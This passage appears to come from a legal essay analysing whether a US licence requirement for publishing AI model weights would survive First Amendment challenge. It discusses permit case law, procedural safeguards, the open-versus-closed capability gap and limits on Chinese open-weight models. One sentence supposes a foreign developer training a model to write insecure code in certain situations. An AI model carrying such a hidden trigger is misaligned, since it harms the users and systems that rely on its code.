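The government would argue that it doesn't need these safeguards, relying on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002). Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people. Campaigners for legal marijuana, who had received some permits and not others, said that the city should have to go to court whenever it refused one. The justices unanimously disagreed. Chicago could refuse a permit for any of 13 reasons, such as unpaid damage from an earlier event, and none of them concerned what a speaker might say.

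Even so, the U.S. Supreme Court required adequate standards and effective review by a court, because an official with too much discretion might favour speakers he agrees with. Chicago met that requirement by listing the grounds on which it could refuse a permit, deciding within 28 days and explaining each refusal.

Like Chicago's list, the hacking test does not depend on the applicant's opinions. But Chicago required park permits from picnickers and football players as well as protesters, partly because two groups cannot use the same field at once. The licence law applies only to people who want to publish something, and any number of models can be online at the same time. A court would have to extend *Thomas* considerably to apply it to this law.

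*FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about adult businesses, may be a closer comparison. Dallas licensed these businesses because of their effects on the neighbourhood, such as crime, and did not review individual films or magazines. The lead opinion required a short deadline for licensing decisions and prompt access to a judge, but did not require the city to start the lawsuit and prove its case. One reason was that a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue. That is also true of a company that has spent a billion dollars on a model, but much less true of a university group that wants to give one away.

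A court that considered weights to be speech would therefore very probably require clear standards, a deadline and access to a judge. It might also require the government to carry the burden of proof, but that is harder to predict.

The safeguards also give a judge no standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish. Maryland's censors would have had to prove that a film was obscene, and obscenity has no First Amendment protection. The Supreme Court has not recognised a similar category for dangerous software. If the hacking threshold survives scrutiny, though, the judge's job is fairly simple, because the government only has to prove that the laboratory's model exceeds it.

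The laboratory would prefer the standard from the Pentagon Papers case. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, so he would not stop it. A score of 60% on simulated networks would fall far short of that standard. Mark and Scher would apply the standard to a ban on publishing AI research but treat the licensing of models as an administrative restraint, for which good procedure may be enough. That distinction seems right as long as officials apply a general rule. If the department singled out particular models from one laboratory, as it did in June with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its order would look much more like an injunction against a newspaper.

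A court once let the government stop publication even under the strictest standard, in a 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, which left little to protect by restraining the magazine.

### The case for safeguards either way

Vagle takes a third position, that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights are speech.

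Mark and Scher give similar advice, although they think weights are probably unprotected. They tell policymakers to assume a high level of protection, to avoid litigation after a rule takes effect. Mark, who did most of the work, presents the paper as a starting point for later research, on a constitutional topic outside the expertise of the team that supervised it. But the advice is sound even if they are wrong that weights are unprotected.

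If Congress leaves the safeguards out because it believes that weights are not speech, and a court later holds that they are, the court might block the whole law. Until Congress passed a new one, any developer could publish weights, and nobody could recall them afterwards. A government that fears irreversible releases therefore has more reason than most to write a law that would survive a ruling that weights are speech.

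The safeguards would also be fairly easy for the government to provide. A film board might review hundreds of films a year, but only a few developers can train a model near the frontier, so the government would rarely have to go to court. Most of the safeguards would be useful even if the Constitution did not require them. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, has called the current federal review of advanced models "de facto licensing". It quotes a description of the models involved as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A developer planning a release for next spring cannot tell from that description whether its model will qualify, but it could tell from a published test with a pass mark.

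The government could publish the type of task and the pass mark but keep the individual test networks secret, which would address any objection from officials that a public test shows attackers what to aim for. Judges already decide patent cases about computer chips with the help of expert witnesses, and they could do the same here if officials object that few judges know anything about hacking.

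Some free-speech advocates would object that better procedures make censorship look respectable. Justice William Douglas, joined only by Justice Hugo Black, agreed that Freedman should win but wrote that no form of film censorship was permissible, "no matter how speedy or prolonged it may be". If weights turn out to be fully protected speech, the two justices' view will be more attractive, because the safeguards exist to separate protected from unprotected expression and little of what was reviewed would be unprotected.

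### Whether a licence would reduce the danger

Under either form of scrutiny, the government would need evidence about how much danger open weights add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. NTIA called this the marginal risk in 2024. It found too little evidence at the time to justify restrictions, but also too little to rule them out for the future. Models have improved so much since then that this finding would be of little help to a court assessing the laboratory's model. The concept is still useful because a court applying *Turner* would ask nearly the same question.

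The most relevant recent figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months at cybersecurity tasks, which suggests how much time a licence requirement could gain.

Suppose a closed model first passes the hacking threshold on January 1. If Epoch's estimate holds, a published model will reach the same level in July or early August. The effect of refusing the laboratory a licence depends on when its own model is ready:

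- **In January**, a refusal could keep this ability out of general circulation for six or seven months.
- **In June**, it would gain one or two months.
- **In September**, it would gain nothing, because anyone could already download a comparable model.

The figure is an estimate from past models, and the gap could close or widen. But a six-month delay can be valuable in cybersecurity, because software companies can use a closed model to find flaws and release fixes. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because no similar update can make people immune to a new virus.

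The laboratory would argue that a licence law could restrict an American model while a better Chinese one was freely available. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open model in early December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, which was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

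The government can reasonably reply that developers can train a published model further, so a frontier model from Boston could help foreign laboratories improve their own and might narrow the gap. A licence would then protect the lead as well as the single model. This argument is plausible, but it concerns the most advanced American models and would not justify restricting a model worse than those foreign laboratories already have.

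The law would therefore be much easier to defend if the threshold rose as more dangerous models were published. With a fixed threshold, it might be well tailored at first but useless a year later. Congress could instead require a licence only for models clearly more dangerous than any whose weights are already public anywhere in the world. The 2025 rule did something similar by exempting closed models that were no better than published ones.

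In the 1990s the government avoided this debate because President Clinton's order kept evidence about foreign encryption products out of court. Keeping evidence out would be risky for the government if weights are speech. In the TikTok case, it offered classified evidence that the company could not see, and the Supreme Court decided the case without that evidence. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased the Court had done so.

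### Weights published abroad

If Chinese models weaken the case for an American licence, Congress might try to keep Americans from using them. The idea was already controversial in July 2026, when talk of limits on Chinese and open-weight models led Nvidia to organise the industry letter defending them. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed later but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Techdirt accused it in the headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

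In November the Republican chairs of two House committees made a narrower proposal to keep Chinese open models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Such limits would be fairly easy to defend. The government can usually choose what software contractors use on government work, and a power company barred from running a model in its control room can still study it elsewhere.

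A ban on downloading the models would be much harder to defend. Moonshot could not challenge it from Beijing, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans who wanted the models could sue in their own right. In *Lamont*, the Court thought that having to send back a card would deter people from receiving a magazine from communist China, especially those whose jobs depended on a security clearance. A rule that made Americans register with the government before downloading a Chinese model would deter people in much the same way.

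*Lamont* protects magazine readers, however, so the users would first have to persuade the court that downloading weights is a way of receiving information. This would be easier to argue about a language model that answers history questions than about one that controls a robot.

The government would cite the TikTok case in reply, but its main reason for the law in that case does not apply to downloaded weights. TikTok sent data about its users to a company under Chinese control. A person who runs Moonshot's Kimi model on her own computer doesn't have to send anything to China. The reason applies much better to Moonshot's hosted service, whose customers send their questions to the company.

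The government could instead argue that a Chinese developer might have trained its model to write insecure code in certain situations. That reason would be content-neutral, but the government would need some evidence that the danger was realistic. If the government argued that Chinese models spread propaganda, it would be objecting to the content of their output, and a court would apply strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court did not rely on the similar fear that China would secretly change which videos TikTok showed.

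Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Congress could make American websites remove the files, which would inconvenience most users. But many people already have copies, and file-sharing networks have no central operator whom Congress could order to remove them. A ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies from using the models, including companies that use them to find flaws in their own software.
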